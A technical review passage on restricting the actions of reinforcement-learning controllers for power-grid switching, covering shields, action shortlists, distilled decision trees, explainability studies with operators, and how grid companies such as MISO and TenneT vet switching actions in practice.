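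The shield contributed little to the hierarchical controller's success. It averaged 0.25 vetoes per episode over 20 episodes, or five vetoes in 4,000 steps, so at least 15 episodes finished without any intervention. The difference must come mostly from the policy, but the paper does not make clear what is special about it. The appendix defines the two levels of the hierarchy as a policy that picks an action from the library and a shield that checks it, which describes the plain policy with a shield equally well. The outage test also omits the hierarchical policy without a shield, which would have shown how much the shield added.

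A policy that had learned to almost never act could produce just as few vetoes. Malik does not report how often the controller acted, or how an agent that never acts would have performed. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests on the 14-substation grid, the do-nothing agent survived 21% of a 28-day episode, or about 1,700 steps. If failures come at a constant rate, an agent with that record would average about 189 steps in a test capped at 200, slightly better than Malik's shielded policy in normal conditions and clearly better than the plain one.

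### A test that every controller passed

On the large grid, all four controllers survived all 200 steps, but that is less than 17 hours of operation and so is weak evidence of endurance. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (Dwivedi, Paternain and Tajer, 2024) reports that a do-nothing agent lasted 4,734 steps on average on a grid with the same number of lines.

The peak loadings don't show an advantage for the hierarchical design either. Without a shield, the plain policy peaked at 0.88 and the hierarchical policy at 0.98, the closest to the limit. The complete system peaked at 0.87. Malik still writes that plain policies broke limits or ended early on this grid too. The paper also doesn't explain how a network trained to choose among 21 actions can choose among 60, the number the same library would contain on a grid with 59 lines.

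Several details of the experiment differ from one part of the paper to another:

| Detail | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Loading above which the shield vetoes | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Replacement for a vetoed action | Nearest safe action | Do nothing |
| Available actions | Line switching, power station adjustments and substation changes | Do nothing and line disconnections |
| Controller that tests the shield alone | Random or heuristic policy | Trained policy |
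| Time of the forced outage | During the episode | At the start |
| Size of the large grid | 59 lines and 37 loads | 118 buses |
| Vetoes by the complete system on the large grid | 10.0 | 12.4 |

The reported 59 lines and 37 loads match the competition grid with 36 substations, so the mention of 118 buses is probably a mistake. If the controller used to test the shield alone chose actions at random, its 158 steps show how a shield affects an untrained policy, and the gap between 158 and 200 steps may be due to training rather than hierarchy. The text still contains an instruction to replace two figures with charts from a draft.

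All of Malik's controllers share one action space, so comparing them can't show how much the library reduces performance. Results from other experiments on the same 14-substation grid suggest the reduction could be large. Van der Sar and colleagues' greedy agent, which could choose from 73 substation arrangements, survived 99.7% of the steps in episodes of 8,064. Malik's shielded policy survived 94% of the steps in normal tests a fortieth as long. The two agents differ in more than their actions, but a controller that can only disconnect lines can use none of those 73 arrangements.

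### Predicting the risk of every action

Other designs keep more actions available and narrow them down in each state, which could recover some of what a fixed library leaves out. Dogoulis and Cordy shortlist the actions that a neural network predicts will give the lowest line loadings. They trained the network on one-step simulations of dangerous states. In operation, it compares actions in place of the simulator and needs much less computation.

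The controller also uses the predicted loading $\hat\rho(a)$ to adjust the policy's score $l(a)$ for each action on the shortlist, so that the final probabilities are

$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\!\Big(l(a)-\frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\hat\rho(a)\Big).$$

The factor $\exp(-\hat\rho(a)/\tau)$ is called a Gibbs prior, after a formula from statistical physics in which states with lower energy are more probable. A smaller $\tau$ or a larger $\beta$ gives the predicted risk more weight. If two actions have scores of 1 and 0 and predicted loadings of 1.05 and 0.90, the policy would choose the second action 27% of the time without the prior and 62% of the time with $\beta/\tau=10$.

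The next table compares the controller with PPO on the full list and with a stronger reference agent. The reference is the greedy agent on the two smaller grids and, on the largest, the 2023 competition winner's agent limited to switching actions. The source does not give the greedy agent's steps on the grid with 36 substations.

| Grid | Actions kept | Steps: PPO | Steps: shortlist | Steps: reference | Milliseconds per step: PPO, shortlist, reference |
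|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 64 of 209 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 | 0.009, 0.032, 0.190 |
| 36 substations | 512 of 66,978 | 1,391 | 1,774 | – | 4.1, 0.9, 184 |
| 118 substations | 512 of 73,357 | 113 | 435 | 718 | 18.5, 32.4, 81.5 |

On the smallest grid, both the shortlist controller and the greedy agent reached the end of all five test weeks, so the test was too easy to show any loss from the shortlist. On the 36-substation grid, the shortlist controller earned 94.6% of the greedy agent's reward. The 5.4% gap could come from useful actions outside the shortlist or from poor choices within it.

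The running times are averages over all simulated steps, including steps without danger, when the agents do nothing. The controller does more work per decision than PPO but was faster on the grid with 36 substations, probably because its grid was in danger less often. A decision in an emergency would take longer than the average of 0.9 milliseconds.

Only the largest grid had an opponent, which could disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each region. The controller could take only one switching action per step, which was a particular handicap on this grid, so its shorter survival there is weak evidence against changing the shortlist from state to state.

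The network's prediction determines whether the remedy for a rare fault enters the shortlist, and the network must make that prediction for a state unlike most of its training data. The network also learns a separate representation of each of the 73,357 actions, and its training data may include few examples of the remedy. The shortlist is not a safety check, because it includes the actions with the 512 lowest predictions even if all of those predictions are above 1.

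Dogoulis and Cordy did not test their policy with a fixed list of 512 actions. That comparison would show whether the benefit comes from changing the list or just from shortening it.

### Using power-flow estimates to guide exploration

Dwivedi and colleagues narrow the choice while the agent is exploring during training. Their controller disconnects and reconnects lines. Disconnecting one line can relieve another by sending power along different routes, and engineers can estimate the effect without a full simulation. If line $k$ carries a flow $F_k$, the flow on line $\ell$ after $k$ opens is approximately

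$$F_\ell^{\text{new}}\approx F_\ell+D_{\ell k}F_k,$$

where $D_{\ell k}$ is the line outage distribution factor. For example, suppose line $\ell$ carries 210 MW and has a limit of 200. Opening a line that carries 100 MW, with a factor of −0.15, would reduce the flow on $\ell$ to 195 MW.

Whenever the agent explores in a dangerous state, the program uses these factors to find lines whose removal would bring the most heavily loaded line below its limit. It rejects any removal that would overload another line, then adds all permitted reconnections to the list of options. The agent tries the action with the highest estimated reward. Random exploration is less productive because disconnecting a random line often leads to a rapid blackout. After 14 hours of training, the guided agent had made about 136 decisions per training episode, compared with 31 for an agent that explored at random.

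Dwivedi and colleagues tested the agents in 32 episodes on a 36-substation grid and 34 episodes on a 118-substation grid. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 8,062, with no penalty for switching.

| Agent | 36 substations | 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4,734 | 4,372 |
| Line switching, random exploration | 5,929 | 4,813 |
| Line switching, guided exploration | 6,657 | 5,767 |
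| Switching and generator adjustments, random exploration | 6,766 | 4,881 |
| Switching and generator adjustments, guided exploration | 7,176 | 6,096 |

Guidance improved survival on both grids but added no actions to the list, so it reduced the learning shortfall but did not change the optimality gap.

Adding generator adjustments to the list lengthened the guided agent's survival by 519 steps on the smaller grid and about 330 on the larger one. On the 36-substation grid, the list grew from 119 to 169 actions while training time stayed the same, so easier learning is unlikely to explain the gain. A library limited to line switching therefore probably excludes useful actions, although adjusting generators costs money and none of these agents could rearrange a substation. The figures come from the best trained models, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs.

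The tests also included an optimisation program that chose which lines to switch to reduce overloads at each step. It survived 4,063 steps on 36 substations, fewer than doing nothing did, another example of how an improvement at one step can cause harm later.

### Masking all but one substation

The hierarchical controller of Manczak and colleagues narrows the choice of actions without a forecast. Its first policy picks one of the seven controllable substations on the 14-substation grid, and a mask then hides every action at the other substations. The second policy chooses from the remaining 3 to 26 of the 106 actions. No action is permanently removed. The mask divides the decision into smaller parts but does not test whether an action is safe.

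The harder of Manczak and colleagues' two tests disconnected a random line twice a day for four hours. They limited these outages to five lines to keep the grid operable. A good controller therefore had a chance of surviving, unlike in van der Sar and colleagues' test, where every agent soon failed.

The best version of the hierarchical agent survived 64% of the steps over 200 test episodes. That was more than 5.6 times as long as the greedy agent, which had the same 106 actions and did not complete a single episode. Since the actions were the same, the greedy agent did worse because it did not plan ahead. Any filter that makes its final choice by the lowest predicted loading may have the same problem, however complete its list of candidates.

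The result is weaker evidence about the value of the mask, because PPO also did relatively well when it chose directly from all 106 actions. That version did better than one in which PPO picked the substation and a greedy search picked the arrangement.

Learning at both levels was also unreliable. Some of the 12 training runs improved steeply while the others remained poor, and the test result comes from the best model. Both policies receive the same reward, so when the first picks a substation where no action can help, training also penalises the second.

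Manczak and colleagues expect their design to suit larger grids because the number of substations grows slowly and each one has its own limited set of arrangements, but they left testing this to future work. On the 36-substation grid, one substation has nearly all the switching actions, so the mask would still leave about 65,000 actions whenever the first policy picked that substation.

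## Measurements of how understandable restricted controllers are

Malik expects a fixed library to make a controller easier to interpret as well as safer, but the grid experiments described so far measured survival, line loadings and vetoes, not how well people understood the controller. An operator who sees a proposal to rearrange substation 4 may want to know what the action does, why the policy chose it, and why the controller ruled out an alternative such as opening line 3.

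A short library mainly helps people understand what the actions do. Engineers can study 200 switching actions in advance, draw a diagram of each and describe its usual effects, which nobody could do for 66,810 actions. Each action's effect still depends on the state of the grid.

The list of actions is much less useful for understanding why the policy chooses one of them. A neural network that chooses among ten actions may base its choice on hundreds of measurements, as it would with ten thousand actions. An operator who knows all ten may still be unable to predict which one the network will choose next.

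*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which air traffic controllers watched two programs direct simulated aircraft by changing their heights and headings, instructions that controllers give every day. The controllers generally found the simpler, rule-based program easy to interpret, but they could not work out why it kept steering one aircraft that they thought should have returned to its own navigation.

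The reason an action was ruled out depends on which part of the controller ruled it out. If the action is missing from the library, the explanation is in the designers' notes, and the publications on several grid controllers don't give one. If a shield blocked the action by comparing a prediction with a limit, as Malik's does, the display could show both numbers, for example that opening line 3 would raise a loading to 1.20 when the limit is 0.98. A blocked action is harder to explain when the danger is several steps ahead.

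### A decision tree that imitates a grid policy

Researchers can make a policy's choices more readable by training a simpler program to imitate it, which they call distillation. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, applied it to a controller for the 14-substation grid:

1. They trained a PPO agent, the teacher, with 219 available actions.
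2. They recorded states in which at least one line had a loading above 0.85. For each state, they drew three actions at random according to the teacher's probabilities.
3. They trained a decision tree to predict the recorded actions. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain line is on busbar 1, until it reaches a leaf that specifies an action.

They limited the tree to 100 leaves. For comparison, they also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees.

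The teacher used 149 of its 219 actions in the recorded states, but two dominated: one rearrangement of substation 8, chosen about 2,700 times, and one of substation 3, chosen about 1,540 times. The tree therefore mostly had to learn when to use these two. Other agents on this grid also relied on a few actions.

The table shows the results over 100 test episodes of three weeks (6,048 steps) each.

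| Controller | Nodes | Matches the teacher's top choice | Average steps survived | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| PPO teacher | – | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree's agreement with the teacher rose from 78.3% to 99.9% when any of the top three actions counted as a match. High agreement is easier to reach when one action dominates. In the published diagram of the tree's top levels, a single branch covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts the same rearrangement of substation 8. A rule that always chose that action would be a useful baseline for the 78.3%.

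A copy can outperform its teacher because, as Dmitruka and Freivalds point out, the teacher had not finished learning and still chose partly at random. By the end of training, its choices were about as unpredictable as an even draw among four actions. If the teacher gives the best action a probability of 60% in each of five emergencies, it will take the best action in all five only 8% of the time. A tree trained on its choices learns the most common one in each emergency and takes it every time.

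Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest two further reasons. The tree learned only from stressed states, where decisions matter most, and busbar positions may be a simpler guide to switching than line loadings. They did not test the three explanations separately. Having the teacher always take its most probable action would show how much of the gain comes from removing randomness.

The teacher was also easy to outperform, since Van der Sar and colleagues' greedy agent completed every four-week episode on the 14-substation grid when it had at least 133 actions. The comparison with the teacher therefore shows that a small tree can improve on a half-trained policy, but it is not evidence that such a tree can match a strong controller.

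### Why the tree does not explain the network

The tree and the teacher often choose the same action but depend on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each controller depended on each input by shuffling that input's values between states. The teacher depended most on the loading of line 11, while the tree depended most on which busbar one grid element was attached to. This may be because every training example had a heavily loaded line, so loading did less to distinguish examples.

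Reading the tree shows why it selects each action. This is useful if the tree itself controls the grid, but the tree could be a misleading explanation of the neural network, even in states where both select the same action.

Operators think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar, so Dmitruka and Freivalds expect them to find the tree's rules easier to check than rules based on loadings. But the same busbar arrangement can occur with very different power flows, and a tree based mainly on the arrangement may respond to them identically.

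In one test episode, the tree kept the grid running for all three weeks but briefly pushed a line's loading above 1.2. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the tree may not have distinguished finely enough between similar states. An engineer could trace the overload to a particular rule, though only after it had happened. This would be much harder with a neural network. Dmitruka and Freivalds do not regard the tree as certified safe, and they recommend a separate filter on its actions.

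In another episode, all four controllers failed at about the same time, including the one that did nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that such cases may need a richer set of actions or longer planning. The failure does not show whether a remedy is missing from the 219 actions, is a sequence that none of the controllers found, or does not exist. Reading the tree would not help, because it contains only the actions that the teacher chose.

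Dmitruka and Freivalds, whose study involved no operators, judge the tree to be readable based on its size and structure, although its longest path has 18 tests.

### Explaining why a shield blocks an action

The distilled tree explains the policy's choices. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the shield, which is usually a huge table of states and the actions allowed in each. The paper's program computes the risk of every action, as for a probabilistic shield, and sorts the states into four classes. The last column applies these classes to the earlier example of a line that trips after three overloaded steps, with no risk allowed.

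| Class | Definition | Overload example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the risk limit | Normal |
| Critical | Some actions are within the limit and others are not | Fresh, Halfway |
| Dangerous | No action is within the limit, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Late |
| Unsafe | The system has already broken the safety rule | Tripped |

The explanation then has three levels, and the user decides how far to go:

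1. A decision tree, built before the controller goes into service, gives the class of the current state and the conditions that put it there. Fresh is critical because the line has been overloaded for one step and relief takes two.
2. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in that group of states. In Fresh, it allows switching and blocks waiting.
3. For a blocked action, a diagram shows what could follow, assuming that the controller takes the safest available actions from then on. Waiting leads to Late, where both actions trip the line.

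When outcomes are uncertain, the diagram includes the most probable bad sequences until their combined probability exceeds the shield's risk limit. In one test, a robot crossed a slippery frozen lake with holes, and the shield allowed a risk of up to 7.5%. The diagram for one blocked move showed sequences ending in a hole, and their combined probability was 8%.

The tests also included a car that had to keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles on a highway and an aircraft that had to stay near the centre line while taxiing. The table gives each shield's size as a lookup table and the number of nodes in the trees.

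| Task | Table entries | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

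Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the hardest case, a single tree cuts 232,216 entries to 555 nodes. With the tree divided into two levels, a user with a question about one state needs only about 100 nodes, 57 in the first-level tree and about 45 in the second. In three of the six cases, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single tree, so the division helps mainly when the shield is complicated.

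Averages can also hide a difficult explanation. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one second-level tree had 81 nodes while the others were small. To check the whole shield in advance, a reviewer needs all of the second-level trees, which together could be larger than the single tree.

The size of a tree also depends on which quantities its tests can use. Rieder and colleagues supplied quantities such as the distance to the nearest hole, or the distance left before braking becomes unsafe. They note that adding one more would greatly shrink the largest highway tree, but defining it takes detailed knowledge of the task. On a power grid, a single test might check whether any line would overload after the worst possible line failure. This would keep the tree small, but each use of the test would require many simulations, and an operator would have to trust the result.

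Rieder and colleagues measure explainability only by tree size and leave a user study to future work. Their trees have an advantage over the distilled grid policy because the first-level tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so the explanation of a veto is as reliable as the model behind the shield. The explanation does not cover how the policy chooses among the allowed actions, and in a safe state all actions are allowed.

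### Explanations from typical days and hypothetical changes

Another way to explain a controller's choice is to show a similar case. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy in Distribution Network Control* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2025) tried this on a simulation of a real low-voltage network in Slovenia with 26 consumers, seven of whom have small solar plants. A PPO agent adjusted the consumption and generation of those seven every 15 minutes to keep voltages within limits.

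Their program divided the agent's recorded behaviour into day-long stretches, sorted these into three groups by similarity and took a typical day from each group as a prototype. A new controller then calculated its actions from how closely the current situation resembled each prototype. Its explanations have the form "this resembles prototype 2, so do what fits prototype 2".

The prototypes used to explain the controller also limit what it can do, so the experiment measured how much reward was lost by using them. Over 20 test episodes, the original policy earned an average reward of 221.8, and the version with day-long prototypes earned 211.5, which is 4.7% less. A version whose prototypes were single moments earned only 0.5% less than the original, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in so few episodes.

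The three groups overlapped heavily, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. The program also measures similarity inside the neural network, so an operator cannot easily check why it matched a given day with a particular prototype. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that their method does not identify unusual situations that may be important. Explanations by resemblance are least informative for a rare fault, which resembles no typical day. They did not test the explanations on users.

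In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, a 2025 paper for an Italian conference, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini call explainability an open challenge. They plan to use counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the input that would have changed the decision. For example, an operator might see that the controller would have done nothing if the loading on line 7 had been 0.91 instead of 0.96. Such explanations would directly address the policy's reasons, but the paper does not test them. Its experiments concern safer training on a six-substation grid, where the agent adjusts power continuously instead of choosing from a list of actions.

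### What studies with grid operators have measured

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether grid operators understand a reinforcement learning controller with a fixed library, or whether they notice its mistakes. The closest evidence concerns GridOptions, a tool used by the Dutch grid company TenneT. The tool suggests several plans for relieving overloads expected within the next 24 hours, and human operators make every decision. It finds the plans by optimisation rather than reinforcement learning.

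*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Three then did freer tasks and rated the tool's usability and the workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
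|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Task success meant finding the right steps in the interface, so it does not measure whether an operator understood why the tool suggested a plan. The usability score may be too high, because the researchers picked two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round.

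Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to look up the exact switching actions in a drawing of the substation, because they already knew the actions. This supports the idea, relevant to fixed libraries, that people need little explanation of what a familiar action does. But an operator who skipped the drawing would have been less likely to notice a wrong switch in a plan. Viebahn and colleagues note that the test included no poor suggestions, so it could not measure error detection.

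Other work is still at the design stage. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, proposes ways for operators and software to exchange ideas, but reports no measurements of trust or understanding. The European project AI4REALNET has defined tests of trust and workload for electricity, railway and air traffic control, but its progress report to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, gives no results from operators.

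*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment in which 92 people responded to alarms in a simulated chemical plant, with one group of 23 supported by an AI system. Most participants were not professional operators, and the average age was 25. The study shows that researchers can compare kinds of support under controlled conditions, but its participants are a poor substitute for experienced grid operators.

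### Whether familiar actions invite too much trust

A library of familiar actions could make operators less careful. If every action the controller proposes looks like something they would do themselves, they may approve one without checking whether it suits the situation.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, gave 16 professional air traffic controllers advice on keeping aircraft apart. The controllers accepted advice more often, and responded faster, when it matched their own way of solving the problem. Westin, Borst and colleagues later studied 34 controllers in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, and also found that the advice's similarity to a controller's own solutions affected acceptance and agreement. Controllers responded more positively when the advice kept aircraft about as far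 apart as they would have kept them.

Neither study measured whether controllers caught unsafe advice. Accepting good advice quickly is a benefit, so supporting the objection would require evidence that familiarity also makes people accept bad advice.

Research on other tasks makes that plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Approving a familiar switching action takes one click, while checking it may require a new simulation.

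Adding explanations may not solve the problem. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Joint decisions were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

The main reply is that professionals behave differently on tasks from their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive reliance on automated advice and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, the evidence of excessive reliance was much weaker in studies that used experts on realistic tasks. Many of the others used paid online workers who had little reason to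 check carefully. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the pattern.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) found that British air traffic controllers keep reassessing how far they can trust each tool as part of their daily work. In a test of two air traffic programs, Procter and colleagues found that controllers did not always trust a program when they could see its reasons. The controllers judged whether it was directing traffic competently, and they grew more negative when it repeated a mistake.

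Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched eight TenneT operators during two half shifts. The operators checked both their tools' output and their own choices against other systems before acting, because they were responsible for the result. When the load on part of the grid reached 120% of its limit, one operator thought of two familiar ways to redirect the power, simulated both before acting, and found neither good enough. He then isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the overload but gave up N-1 security until power stations could adjust.

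Koster found that operators cross-check when their workload allows it, but that in an emergency they sometimes watch only the chart of line loadings. The learned controllers in the grid experiments mostly act when a line is close to its limit, which is when operators have the least time to examine a proposal.

Experience can also mislead the operator and the controller in the same way. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots, some participants decided for themselves first and then treated a matching recommendation as confirmation. This is sensible if the recommendation comes from an independent source. But if experts chose the library from the actions they normally use, it may lack the same unusual remedy that the operator has overlooked, and agreement between operator and controller then adds little assurance.

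A direct test of whether familiarity causes unwarranted trust would show operators correct and incorrect proposals, with familiar and unfamiliar actions in each group. It would have to count both missed errors and wrongly rejected proposals. If 980 of 1,000 proposals are correct, an operator who approves everything makes the right decision 98% of the time but catches none of the 20 errors. If familiarity does cause unwarranted trust, operators should miss a larger share of the errors that involve familiar actions, even with the same time and information to check them.

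## Use by grid operators and in other industries

Grid operators used prepared lists of actions long before researchers trained controllers to choose from them. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review of switching tools by Great Britain's grid operator, describes a longstanding manual practice of relieving the grid with one pre-identified switching action, or in rare cases two. Meppelink, Rajaei and Cremer (2025), in *A hybrid curriculum learning and tree search approach for network topology control*, write that operators rely on experience or predefined manuals because finding the best sequence of actions in real time is hard. They warn that this can lead to poor performance and, in extreme cases, blackouts.

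### Manuals and automatic schemes

Operators can carry out a prepared action before or after something fails. German operators mostly act before, paying for redispatch to maintain N-1 security. Lindner (2026), a doctoral thesis from Dortmund, examines curative actions, which operators prepare in advance but carry out only after a failure. If redispatch costs €10,000 an hour and the failure happens once in 1,000 hours, acting in advance costs €10 million over that period, while acting afterwards costs perhaps a few hours' worth of redispatch. However, a curative action must work before the overloaded lines trip.

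When a person could not react in time, operators install a remedial action scheme, an automatic device that detects one predetermined condition and triggers a set response, such as disconnecting a power station when a particular line trips. It works like one row of the look-up table that Hagmar and colleagues compared with a learned controller.

### How an action gets onto a list

In North America, the reliability standard PRC-012-2 governs these automatic schemes. Before a scheme enters service, its owner must send the design to the reliability coordinator, which oversees security across a wide area, and resolve any problems found in the review. The coordinator has four months to complete that review. Planners then re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, including what would happen if it operated by mistake. Each time a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have,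 the owner must investigate within 120 days.

Switching actions that people carry out can go through a similar review. Strategic Partnerships, a trade publisher, describes the process at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States:

1. A company that trades in MISO's electricity market proposes a specific switching action to relieve a costly bottleneck.
2. MISO and the owner of the affected lines check whether the action is reliable.
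3. MISO separately checks whether it would lower total costs or merely move the congestion elsewhere.
4. An approved proposal becomes an operating guide, which tells operators what to open, when to use the arrangement and when to restore the normal one.

The result closely resembles what Sutton and colleagues call an option, so it comes with conditions for its use, which an entry in a plain action library lacks.

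MISO implemented only five of the 21 proposals that companies submitted in 2024, mostly to deal with equipment outages, and estimated the benefit at $21 million. It approved eight in 2025, when the estimated benefit rose to $113 million. Utility Dive reports that savings for 2026 had reached $95 million by mid-August.

In August 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a similar process for the Southwest Power Pool, whose grid stretches from North Dakota to northern Texas. Local transmission operators can reject a proposal on reliability grounds, and the pool can reverse an approved one if conditions change. In a concurring statement, a commissioner called MISO's savings "real and substantial" and urged other grid operators to follow (FERC, 2026).

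MISO's savings show that a few well-chosen actions can save a great deal. The savings are measured against a grid kept in its normal configuration, so they don't indicate how much is lost by leaving other actions off the list.

NESO's review comes closer to estimating the cost of short lists. It estimates that operators could save a further 1–3% of costs by considering combinations of two or three actions, worth up to £75 million a year for Great Britain. That is 3% of the £2,506 million spent on balancing the grid in 2023/24, so the lower end would be about £25 million. Some university studies put the potential saving at up to half of all congestion costs. NESO discounts these studies because they need long simulations and more simultaneous switching than an operator could carry out. It also notes that the actions in an optimal set have to be carried out together, since doing only some of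 them may not help.

Prepared lists of actions may become outdated as the grid changes. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that Dutch electricity consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable power sources will fall by about 40%. An action that engineers vetted for the old power flows may have a different effect under the new ones.

### When no listed action fits

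Operators who run out of switching actions move on to more expensive measures. Koster describes how operators at the Dutch company TenneT gain authority as the situation worsens. In the normal state, they can postpone maintenance. In the alert state, they ask power producers to reduce output and can pay those who refuse. In an emergency, they can order producers to reduce output.

The overload that Koster watched, in which neither familiar switching action worked, shows why one fallback is rarely enough. Redispatch was too slow to be the first response, so the operator isolated part of the grid, then arranged redispatch with two producers to remove a surplus of 50 MW. He found out only afterwards that the cause was a facility that had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 MW, which is why the forecast had shown no problem. A controller restricted to switching actions could not have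 removed the surplus, and a library built from such forecasts might not have covered the situation.

### A switching action that split the European grid

*Final Report: System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (UCTE, 2007) reconstructs the best-documented case of a misapplied switching action. UCTE was then the association of continental Europe's grid operators.

That evening the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double power line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Flows shifted to other lines, and the one between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf approached its limit. The operators decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. They were in a hurry and relied on experience instead of calculating the effect. The current instead rose by 67 amperes, and the line tripped two seconds later.

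Other lines followed within seconds, and the grid split into three parts. The western part was short of power, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz. Automatic schemes then disconnected around 17,000 MW of demand, which stopped the fall but left more than 15 million households without electricity. The north-eastern part had too much power. Wind turbines there disconnected automatically, as intended, but many reconnected by themselves while operators were still trying to reduce the surplus.

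Joining two busbars is a routine operation that would pass most reviews of individual actions, so a fixed library could easily have included it and would then have permitted it that evening. Simulating the operation beforehand should have revealed the mistake, since the investigators' simulation did. But a shield would also have needed the correct limit for the line. The line's two ends belonged to different companies with different protection settings, and the E.ON Netz operators did not know about the lower setting at the far end.

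### TenneT's fixed shortlist

GridOptions, the tool whose usability TenneT's operators tested, uses a fixed library in real operation, although without a learned policy. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a version for nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Each entry is a plan for a whole day, which specifies how the substations should be arranged at every time step. The tool finds and checks plans as follows:

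1. It calculates line loadings for every permitted arrangement at every time step, with a fast approximation. It leaves out arrangements that divide more than three substations, put fewer than two lines on a busbar, or would split the grid after a single failure.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for long periods.
3. It treats the day as a network of possible switches and finds the path with the lowest total cost. It repeats this with many different weightings of line loading against switching effort.
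4. It groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways.
5. TenneT's operational simulator checks these plans in full, including the loss of each component.

Suppose arrangement A is safe from midnight to 14:00 and arrangement B is safe from 10:00 to midnight. Neither is safe all day, so a library of single arrangements vetted for the whole day would exclude both. However, a plan that switches from A to B at any time between 10:00 and 14:00 would be safe all day.

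The designers had intended to produce new plans every day, but the calculation took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening before they could trust them. In the first deployment, the search therefore runs separately on historical days and produces a fixed shortlist. Only the final check and the display run for each new day. TenneT revises the shortlist periodically, for example once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators.

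A cautious designer of a learned controller might choose a similar arrangement, with a short list that people have reviewed, a new safety calculation for the day in question, and an operator who decides. Simple plans often reduced loading on congested lines by 10–20% compared with no switching, and they also improved on the plans operators usually consider.

Viebahn and colleagues do not report how much better a new search each day would have done. TenneT is unusually well placed to find out, since it has both the shortlist and the program that searches all permitted arrangements. Running both on the same past days would show, within the limits of the model, how often the full search found a plan clearly better than anything on the list.

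### How far learned controllers have come

The sessions that LF Energy, an open-source organisation for the power industry, scheduled for its September 2026 summit in Berlin indicate how far learned controllers have come. In the session most relevant to action libraries, Jendrian (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, presents agents that learn which switching actions to take after a component fails. An action mask limits them to valid switch operations, such as splitting a substation or reconnecting a line.

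The agents use PowSyBl, an open-source program for grid calculations. PowSyBl simulates the failure of a component, applies the proposed response and recalculates the power flows. Training therefore uses the same kind of N-1 check that operators already run. However, a mask that limits the agents to valid operations may still allow unsafe ones.

Jendrian's agents run on SimBench, a benchmark network. The planned demonstration displays the agents' proposals on a map and a control panel. The work simulates a decision-support tool, and the summary does not mention any grid operator that uses it.

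PowSyBl itself is much further along, and many grid operators use it for live calculations, according to the programme of LF Energy (2026). *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (DataCentreNews UK, 2026) reports that TenneT rebuilt its security analysis around PowSyBl and that the new platform made standard checks at least ten times faster. A control room can run PowSyBl every day without using any learned agent, but faster checks could help such agents later by making it practical to simulate more actions before choosing one.

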